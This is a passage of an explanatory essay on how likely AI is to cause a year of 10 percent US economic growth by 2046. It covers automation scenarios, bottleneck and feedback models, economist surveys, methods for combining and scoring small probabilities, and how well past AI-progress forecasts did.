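|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect (percent) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of those done with AI (percent) | 23 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Saving on each (percent) | 27 | 40 | 26 | 36 | 55 |
| Labour's share (percent) | 53.5 | 57 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Productivity gain (percent) | 0.66 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
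| Period (years) | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

(The scenario columns don't multiply out exactly, because Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms.)

The extreme scenario's gain is about twenty times Acemoglu's because several of its inputs are larger. AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, firms use it on 2.6 times as large a share of them, and it saves two to three times as much on each. Because these differences multiply, assumptions that each seem only a little optimistic make the scenario very optimistic overall.

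Acemoglu's low figure rests mainly on his judgement of what AI can do and how many firms will use it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that most of the exposed tasks are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. Better AI would overcome part of this problem. But even if AI took on every task in the economy at his 27 percent saving, the formula would give only 14 percent over the decade, or 1.4 percent a year. Explosive growth requires something the formula leaves out, such as savings that grow every year or output that firms reinvest in more AI.

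### How a one-off gain becomes a year of 15 percent growth

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, although productivity is only 13.4 percent higher. Capital accounts for most of the difference. When AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves from workers to machines, even if the saving is small. Firms therefore want more machines, and building them raises output further. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so total pay is about what it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain.

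Most of the 32 percent gain comes after 2027, and growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. If the same gain took fifteen years, it would add only about 1.9 points a year to ordinary growth of 2 percent. Whether the running example happens, a year of at least 10 percent growth by 2046, therefore depends as much on how quickly firms adopt AI as on how much it can do. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher by 2030, and in the modest one, AI adds less than half a point to growth.

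*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares a gain of this kind to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. A technology that speeds up research, as the microscope did, can raise growth for much longer. This second effect is tiny in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who assume that research receives a fixed share of GDP. A 5 percent gain in GDP therefore raises research spending by 5 percent, and productivity growth from new ideas rises from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound because their model leaves out the possibility that better research speeds up automation.

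### Bottlenecks

Speeding up one task helps less if the work then has to wait for another. A drug company whose AI proposes a thousand compounds a day still has to test them on patients. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the scenarios, calls tasks that hold up the rest weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

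The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI makes a share s of all tasks free and unlimited, and the supply of the others doesn't change, a standard formula for σ below 1 multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that become free (percent) | Output multiplied by, if σ is 0.2 | Output multiplied by, if σ is 0.5 |
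|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.2 | 100 |

Jones calculated that replacing all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That result matches an elasticity of 0.2. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, at which the same replacement would double output, and they acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. The economists' caution about growth therefore depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured well, especially for an economy in which machines do half of the work.

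In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, these effects raise output by about 4 percent by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) uses their paper to explain why the two camps fail to persuade each other. An optimist can accept the theory of weak links and still expect AI and robots to take over the remaining tasks within a few years. That would matter a great deal, since the table shows that at an elasticity of 0.5, raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 percent increases output by another factor of ten.

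### Growth that feeds on itself

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy starts from the long history of accelerating world growth. He defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent in a year. He argues that for most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this loop, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI that can replace researchers and workers would restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI systems.

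Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put this into a short condition. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. A lasting 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent, on the best estimate they found. Growth accelerates if

β + 0.32 > 1

While production needs human workers, β is about one third, as in Wachter and Wachter's model. The sum is then 0.65, so each round of reinvestment brings a smaller return than the last. If AI does the workers' jobs, labour becomes another kind of capital and β rises towards 1. The sum then rises towards 1.32, and once β passes 0.68, each round brings a larger return than the last.

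They also show that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough to build. They estimate that hardware able to do as much computation as a human brain costs about $15,000. If an AI on that hardware were as productive as the average American worker, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output, as many Western countries have, would pass the 30 percent threshold. Two assumptions are doubtful: that software will use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and that the AI can do a plumber's work as well as an accountant's.

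Explosive growth may not require full automation. In *GATE*, a simulation model built by the research group Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, although 30 percent growth requires automating 50 to 70 percent. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that its researchers were surprised by how easily this happened. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues gives a fairly similar result, with AI performing 30 percent of the economy's work (60 percent of half the tasks) and growth reaching 15 percent.

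Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave explosive growth this century a tentative 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. Karger and colleagues cite that estimate as the chance of explosive growth if such AI is developed. But if the chance of automation this century is 70 percent, even odds of both imply a 71 percent chance of explosive growth once AI can do the work, rather than 50 percent.

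### Great capability without double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept nearly everything that technologists claim about AI itself, and they think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10 percent within the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline.

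They agree that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion, but only under conditions that must all hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has made cheap, instead of turning to things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
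- AI automates research, so that technology advances explosively.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 60 percent chance, all five would hold only 8 percent of the time. But AI that could automate research would probably also speed up robotics and help defend computer networks, which raises the chance of all five holding.

The research condition is also stricter than a single year of fast growth requires. In the extreme scenario described above, growth reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from research and no advance in robotics. That scenario still depends on the other conditions, and it leaves out both cyberattacks and any fall in consumer demand. Demand could fall short of output, since total pay is flat and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

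Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Most people would consider it an enormous change if an economy became twice as rich in fifteen years, but that takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make it ten times as rich over the same period. Thinking about levels gives a strong argument against sustained double-digit growth but a weak one against a single year of it, because an economy that grows by 4 percent a year for fourteen years and 10 percent in one ends up only 1.9 times as large.

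People also disagree about how far to trust the models. In the Asterisk debate *The Great Inflection?*, one side argued that a model's simplifications become less trustworthy the further it moves from the conditions it was built for. Tamay Besiroglu replied that farming and industry each brought an acceleration of roughly the size in question, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. But those countries could copy richer ones, so their growth doesn't settle whether the leading economy could grow as fast.

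Moll has bet on his view. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), he pays $80,000 if US GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its earlier peak in any year up to 2033, and otherwise his side receives $20,000. The bet breaks even if the probability of such a rise is 20 percent. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the other side, while Robin Hanson, whose own work suggests that a much faster growth mode is possible, sided with Moll. Moll's acceptance of these stakes shows only that he probably puts the probability below 20 percent, not that he puts it below 1 percent. MacAskill and Patel may need a probability above 20 percent to find the bet attractive, since an extra dollar would be worth less to them in a boom.

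### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues used the split between capability and growth in a large survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. The researchers had invited 4,866 experts, so those who answered may not be typical, although weighting the economists by experience and region made little difference.

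Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today, whether or not firms had adopted it.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Complete half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6 |
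| Moderate | Complete almost all such jobs that take five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47.4 |
| Rapid | Do years of research in months or days; outperform all freelance programmers and clerical workers; help in any home or factory | 14.0 |

Superforecasters put the probability of the rapid scenario at 12.6 percent, and the public put it at 18.1 percent. Everyone then forecast growth, first overall and then assuming each scenario occurred. The table shows annual growth averaged over 2045 to 2049. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's forecasts and then averaged the curves.

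| Group | Median growth overall (percent) | Median growth if progress is rapid, with median 10th and 90th percentiles | Chance of growth above 10 percent, overall (percent) | Same chance if progress is rapid (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| AI experts | 3.0 | 5.3 (2.3 to 9.3) | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) | 0.4 | 5.6 |
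| Public | 2.8 | 4.5 (2.5 to 7.1) | 0.8 | 7.4 |

Economists give the rapid scenario a 14 percent probability and a boom within that scenario a 5 percent chance, so the scenario contributes 0.7 percentage points to their overall chance of 0.9 percent. If new AI systems led them to double the probability of rapid progress, the overall chance would rise only to about 1.6 percent. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, it would rise only to 5 percent.

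Differences between the AI scenarios accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the survey's forecasts, according to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Most of the variance came from people who expected different economic outcomes from the same AI. This is evidence against Cunningham's argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about capability.

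### Neglect or judgement?

The economists' median forecast of 2.5 percent growth is above the two official projections for the late 2040s that Karger and colleagues compare it with, which are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Ageing and slower population growth are pulling the baseline down, so a median that looks ordinary does not necessarily leave out the boom.

You can't tell from a forecaster's median whether she has considered a rare event. Suppose her ordinary expectations for growth have a median of 2.5 percent and a 90th percentile of 4.5 percent. If she adds a 5 percent chance of an enormous boom, her median rises to 2.6 percent and her 90th percentile to about 5.0 percent, however large the boom is. The 90th percentile shows that she allows for a good decade, but a boom with a probability below 10 percent lies beyond it. Nobody was asked directly for the probability of growth above 10 percent,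 so the chances in the table depend on the shape of the fitted curves.

The conditional question is more informative because respondents had to picture AI that does years of research in days. The median economist still expected growth of 3.5 percent, so this forecast doesn't reflect a failure to imagine the technology. The economists' main reason was that firms took decades to make good use of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population, and some thought that rapid progress could itself reduce growth by causing unrest. An older survey of growth to 2100, which Davidson discusses in his Open Philanthropy report, is much weaker evidence of considered judgement, because the experts saw only twentieth-century growth rates and were never asked about explosive growth.

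The forecasts still show slight signs that people neglect the possibility of rapid progress when they forecast growth overall. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6 percent chance and, if it happened, growth above 10 percent a 5.6 percent chance. Multiplied together, these imply at least a 0.7 percent chance of such growth, but their overall forecasts imply only 0.4 percent. For the public, the corresponding figures are at least 1.3 percent and 0.8 percent. The curve-fitting could produce these gaps. So could a tendency for people who think rapid progress unlikely to expect more growth from it. But the gaps would also appear if people give a possibility more weight once a question mentions it.

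The economists' reasoning also has a weakness, because it relies on a few past technologies (electricity, cars and computers), none of which could do research. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) suggests that the two camps differ less in what they believe about AI than in the beliefs they started with. If so, seeing the same demonstration of AI's capabilities will leave them disagreeing about as much as before. An economist who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs a lot of evidence to expect a break from that trend, and evidence about capabilities is only part of it.

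### Combining the estimates

A planner who has to choose one number can't wait for the disagreement to end. Suppose one forecaster gives the running example 0.5 percent and another gives it 30 percent. Their average is 15 percent. The geometric mean of their odds is much lower:

1. Convert each probability to odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen: 0.005/0.995 = 0.0050 and 0.30/0.70 = 0.43.
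2. Multiply the odds and take the square root: √(0.0050 × 0.43) = 0.046.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.046/1.046 = 4.4 percent.

The ordinary average is right if the planner thinks one of the two has the correct model but has no idea which. The probability is then equally likely to be 30 percent or 0.5 percent, which average to about 15 percent. The geometric mean of the odds suits forecasters who look at much the same evidence but misjudge its strength, one overestimating it and the other underestimating it. Such errors multiply the odds, so they tend to cancel when she multiplies the two forecasters' odds together. The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently, because if both forecasters learn something that multiplies their odds by nine, the combined odds rise ninefold too.

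Each method of combining forecasts fails differently. If nine forecasters say 0.5 percent and a tenth says 30 percent, the average is 3.5 percent, mostly because of the tenth forecast. The geometric mean is 0.8 percent and the median is 0.5 percent. But the geometric mean falls to zero if even one forecaster says zero.

Neither method works when forecasters hold separate evidence. If two people start at 1 percent and each sees a different, independent warning sign, both might raise their estimate to 8 percent. Both methods would then give 8 percent, although the two signs together could justify more than 40 percent. This problem rarely arises with AI forecasters, who mostly read the same papers.

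In the survey, the median of the economists' 90th percentiles for growth after rapid progress is 7.0 percent. When Karger and colleagues average the economists' whole probability curves instead, the 90th percentile is 8.4 percent, because the average includes the disagreement between economists as well as each economist's uncertainty. They prefer medians for their main results and cite evidence that medians may be more accurate. For a rare boom, the averaged curves are more useful, since a median discards the forecasts of the few people who expect one.

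For the running example, four rough estimates are available:

| Source | Probability by 2046 (percent) | How it is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Past booms in leading economies | 2 | Base rate, with one boom in ten fast enough |
| Share prices | 4 | Near the middle of a range from 1.5 to 8 |
| Economists in the survey | 2 | 0.9 percent, roughly doubled because one fast year is easier to reach than a five-year average |
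| Erdil and Besiroglu | 17 | Even odds by 2100, spread evenly over the years from 2027 |

The last row is the least certain because explosive growth might be much more likely late in the century than early in it. But that row refers to world growth of 30 percent, which is a far higher threshold than 10 percent in the United States. The table leaves out the bet because including MacAskill and Patel without Moll and Hanson would bias the result, and because the stakes give only a limit on each side's probability.

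The average of the four estimates is 6 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 4 percent. Without Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, the two methods give 2.7 and 2.5 percent. A planner's time is therefore better spent deciding how much weight their argument deserves than choosing between the formulas. If she gives their estimate a tenth of the weight instead of a quarter, and divides the rest equally among the other three, the average falls from 6 percent to about 4.

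## Stating small probabilities and checking them afterwards

The running example is a year of 10 percent US growth by 2046. A forecaster's estimate of 4 percent for this helps a planner only if they both mean the same thing by 4 percent. The planner also needs to know before 2047 whether the forecaster's small probabilities are reliable.

### What people mean by 1 percent

Few people have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. On a scale from 0 to 100, 1 is the smallest whole number above zero, so people tend to choose it for anything they consider very unlikely. Words are even less precise. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* cites research in which the middle half of people's interpretations of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba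 had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report a much larger effect in a survey about human extinction. The institute questioned 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, who first gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten probabilities for comparison and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The comparisons included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

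| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X", with comparisons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5 percent (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2 percent (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The probability of extinction in the first answer is slightly lower than that of tossing four heads in a row, and in the second it is about the same as that of tossing 24 heads in a row. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), an online critique, this difference is a reason to examine the wording of the institute's later surveys closely too.

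The follow-up changed the format and added the comparisons at the same time, so we can't tell which lowered the answers. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some people the same rare events as percentages and others only common events in the "1 in X" format. The lower answers also aren't necessarily closer to what people believe, because a list that includes lightning and future presidents may pull answers down, just as a percentage scale pulls them up.

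The institute did not repeat the comparison with specialists. On the percentage scale, experts had put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3 percent, and superforecasters at 0.38 percent. The format of a question probably has less effect on people who have thought about it for years, but it may still have some. In the discussion *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, one commenter suggests that people often say 0.001 percent when they mean something far smaller, and seldom do the reverse. If most people make that error, taking the median won't remove it.

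A forecaster can reduce the confusion by stating her number in several forms and checking that she still believes it in each.

| Over 20 years | As "1 in X" | Average per year | Heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 1 in 25 | 0.20 percent | Between four and five |
| 2 percent | 1 in 50 | 0.10 percent | Between five and six |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 percent | Ten |

A chance of 1 in 500 a year is about 4 percent over twenty years, so someone who accepts the second figure but finds the first absurdly high is being inconsistent and needs to choose between them. Comparisons with other events help most when some are more likely than the event being judged and others less likely, so that they don't all bias the estimate in one direction.

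It may also help to have one person describe the event and another estimate its probability, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for catastrophes caused by AI. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters working independently would estimate their probability and cost. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In its 2024 questionnaire, it describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifies the street corner and wind speed, and asks for the likely losses. The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical model. It deals only with harms, but the same division of labour would be easy to try with booms.

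### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities usually come from a calculation, and the calculation may rest on a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), where one of their examples was the fear that a particle accelerator near Geneva might destroy the Earth. They split the probability of an event in two:

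probability = chance that the calculation is sound × the probability it gives + chance that it is flawed × the probability if it is flawed

When a calculation gives a probability of one in a billion, the chance that the calculation is wrong is usually much larger, which limits how small a probability anyone can honestly state.

For the running example, suppose an economist treats annual growth as a bell curve with an average of 2.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Growth of 10 percent is then five standard deviations above the average. That has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million a year, or 1 in 170,000 over twenty years. But suppose she also sees a 5 percent chance that the bell curve is the wrong description of the next twenty years, and in that case puts the example at 2 percent. Her probability is then

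0.95 × 0.000006 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, and the bell curve supplies less than a hundredth of it. Making the curve more precise would change almost nothing. Even if the bell curve is right, its width matters a great deal. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1.5, the twenty-year probability is 1 in 570, about 300 times higher.

Mistakes in calculations often come from wrong assumptions rather than slips of arithmetic. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the expected energy because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

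A 5 percent chance that the calculation is flawed is not a 5 percent chance of a boom, so the argument doesn't make every remote event likely. The economist still needs a reason for the 2 percent, perhaps the count of past booms. The argument also limits very high probabilities. If a growth model implies that an explosion is almost certain, but the model has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, she can't justify much more than 95 percent.

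### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Two are commonly used for yes-or-no events. Let f be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Brier score = (f − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(the probability given to what happened)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a forecaster says 4 percent and the event happens, her Brier score is 0.92 and her logarithmic score is 3.22. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.0016 and 0.04.

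Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster expects her best score if she states the probability she believes. For the Brier score, the reason is easy to see. If the true probability is p, the average score works out at

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't affect the first part, and the second is smallest when her forecast f equals the true probability p. Counting correct calls lacks this property because it rewards everyone who rounds 4 percent down to "no."

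Proper scoring rules can still rank the same two wrong forecasts differently. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) compares two forecasts of an event that happens 10 percent of the time. The table adds two more.

| Forecast (percent) | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.0981 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.0900 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.1125 | 0.40 |

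If an event's true probability is 10 percent, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 25 percent, because the Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true rate, and 0 is closer to 10 than 25 is. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* that for any event with a probability below one half, a forecast of zero beats every forecast above twice the true rate. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so in the same example a forecast of 1 percent scores worse on average than 25 percent, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

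When an event has a 10 percent chance of occurring, the Brier score on average ranks a forecast of zero above one of 25 percent. Jewson thinks this is plainly wrong and wants forecasters to use a score based on likelihood instead, such as the logarithmic score. He also claims that the 25 percent forecast has the higher likelihood in every sample, but that is true only once the event has occurred. There is a 35 percent chance that it doesn't occur in ten trials, and the forecast of zero then has a perfect score under both rules. If booms have a probability of 4 percent a year, someone who rules them out has a 44 percent chance of keeping a perfect score for twenty years.

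A drawback of the logarithmic score is that a few outcomes can decide a whole ranking. If one forecaster gives a boom a 4 percent chance every year and another gives it 0.01 percent, a single boom favours the first as much as about 147 quiet years favour the second. Under the Brier score, the figure is about 49 years. Serafini and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to suit the decision that depends on the forecast. For booms the logarithmic score seems the better choice, since a planner who has heard 0.01 percent will prepare very differently from one who has heard 4 percent. But one event is too little evidence to rank two forecasters under either rule.

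### Grading only the events that happened

After a crisis, reporters look for the people who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this rewards the wrong people. The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random, and compares three forecasters. The first knew the predictable part. The second always gave the long-run average. The third, called the extremist, knew the predictable part but always added two and a half standard deviations to it.

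| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always gives the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's errors are about four times as large as the best forecaster's. But anyone who looks only at the extreme outcomes will think the extremist is the best of the three.

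Judging small probabilities has had legal consequences for seismologists. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues mention that estimates from the days before the earthquake put the chance of a strong one near the city at around 0.1 percent. If that was right, about 999 of every 1,000 warnings issued at that probability would have been false alarms.

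Suppose one forecaster gives a technological boom a 30 percent chance every year, another gives it 4 percent, and one boom occurs in 25 years. In the year of the boom, the first has a Brier score of 0.49 and the second has 0.92 (lower scores are better). Over all 25 years, the first averages 0.106 and the second 0.038. A magazine that interviewed whoever had been most confident of the boom would choose the first, who has the worse overall record.

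In a quiet period, people make the opposite mistake and think those who ruled out the boom were wise. Grading every forecast a person made corrects both mistakes. Lerch and colleagues also advise grouping cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, as a calibration check does. Graders can give extreme outcomes more importance by using a weighted version of a proper scoring rule, as long as they still include every case.

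### How little one case proves

Checking the calibration of small probabilities requires many cases. Suppose a forecaster gives 4 percent to each of fifty independent events. If she is well calibrated, two will occur on average, but there is a 13 percent chance that none will (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13). If the true probability of each event were 1 percent, there would be a 61 percent chance that none would occur. Seeing none occur therefore favours 1 percent over 4 percent by less than five to one, and someone with good reasons for 4 percent need not abandon it.

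We can learn even less from one event. The AI company Anthropic has predicted AI that matches Nobel laureates in most fields by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of such powerful AI by then at about 6 percent. If another forecaster says 50 percent and the date passes without such AI, the Brier scores will be far apart, at 0.0036 and 0.25. But the evidence will favour the first forecast by less than two to one, because it gave that outcome a 94 percent chance and the second gave it 50 percent. The post also asks Anthropic for intermediate predictions that people could check earlier.

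*Improving judgments of existential risk* suggests using tournaments to track short-run, verifiable events that might come before a long-run catastrophe. This is also good advice for rare booms. In the running example, these events could include a jump in US output per hour, AI companies' revenue reaching a given level, or a given share of large firms handing a whole department's work to AI. The best questions are those whose answers would change the long-run forecast most.

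Suppose a forecaster initially gives the running example a 4 percent probability, then considers whether US output per hour will grow by at least 4 percent in 2028. She thinks that growth has a 60 percent chance of happening if the example is going to come true and a 10 percent chance if it isn't.

| Growth in output per hour in 2028 | Chance (percent) | New probability of the example (percent) |
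|---|---|---|
| At least 4 percent | 12 | 20 |
| Less than 4 percent | 88 | 1.8 |

By early 2029 she will have a score for her 12 percent and a new estimate for 2046, and her readers will see whether she makes the change she promised. But a good score on the first question doesn't prove that her 60 and 10 percent were right. And if ten related questions all depend on one slowdown in AI, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

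### The record of AI forecasts since 2020

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to such a test. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the advances AI later made.

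| Test | Superforecasters (percent) | Experts on the subject (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. If we multiply each group's four probabilities together, the experts' result is about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the four tests are not independent, because the same improvement in language models drove all of the results. Together they provide little more evidence than a single test would, on which the experts gave what happened two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

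Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median price for 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

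Individual members of both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so always predicting that nothing would happen scored well. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but still no better than extending the trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the tournament can't show which camp to trust about the distant future.

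The Olympiad result was less surprising by the time it came. The 2.3 percent forecast was made in 2022, and people who followed the field had three years to revise it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that the competition's president confirmed a Google DeepMind system had scored 35 points out of 42. On Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, fifteen people forecast when a publicly available model would win gold, a slightly different event. Their median date was November 2025 (*When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*). Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that existing models had already shown the potential for such a score.

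Metaculus users have also changed their minds about general AI. A 2025 review by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, found that their estimate of the wait had fallen from fifty years to five within four years. In July 2026, the site's forecasts were October 2032 for the first general AI system, still about six years away, and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one, which has to pass easier tests. Neither question has an answer yet, so nobody can score the forecasts. Such a large shift in one direction suggests that the early forecasts were too confident of a long wait, but the new dates could still be too early.

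People who already expected fast AI progress have made better forecasts of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts around the start of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
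|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
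| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent |

The same people also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Their median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the models' autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. Three related questions show almost nothing about skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, which is a risk whenever a company's own rating decides the outcome.

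The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and their recent forecasts for AI have again been too low. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14 percent of problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33 percent by the time the institute published its report on the survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

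Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability at the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the progress that the panel expected in eight months had appeared in less than three weeks, though some of it had probably happened earlier and had not yet been measured.

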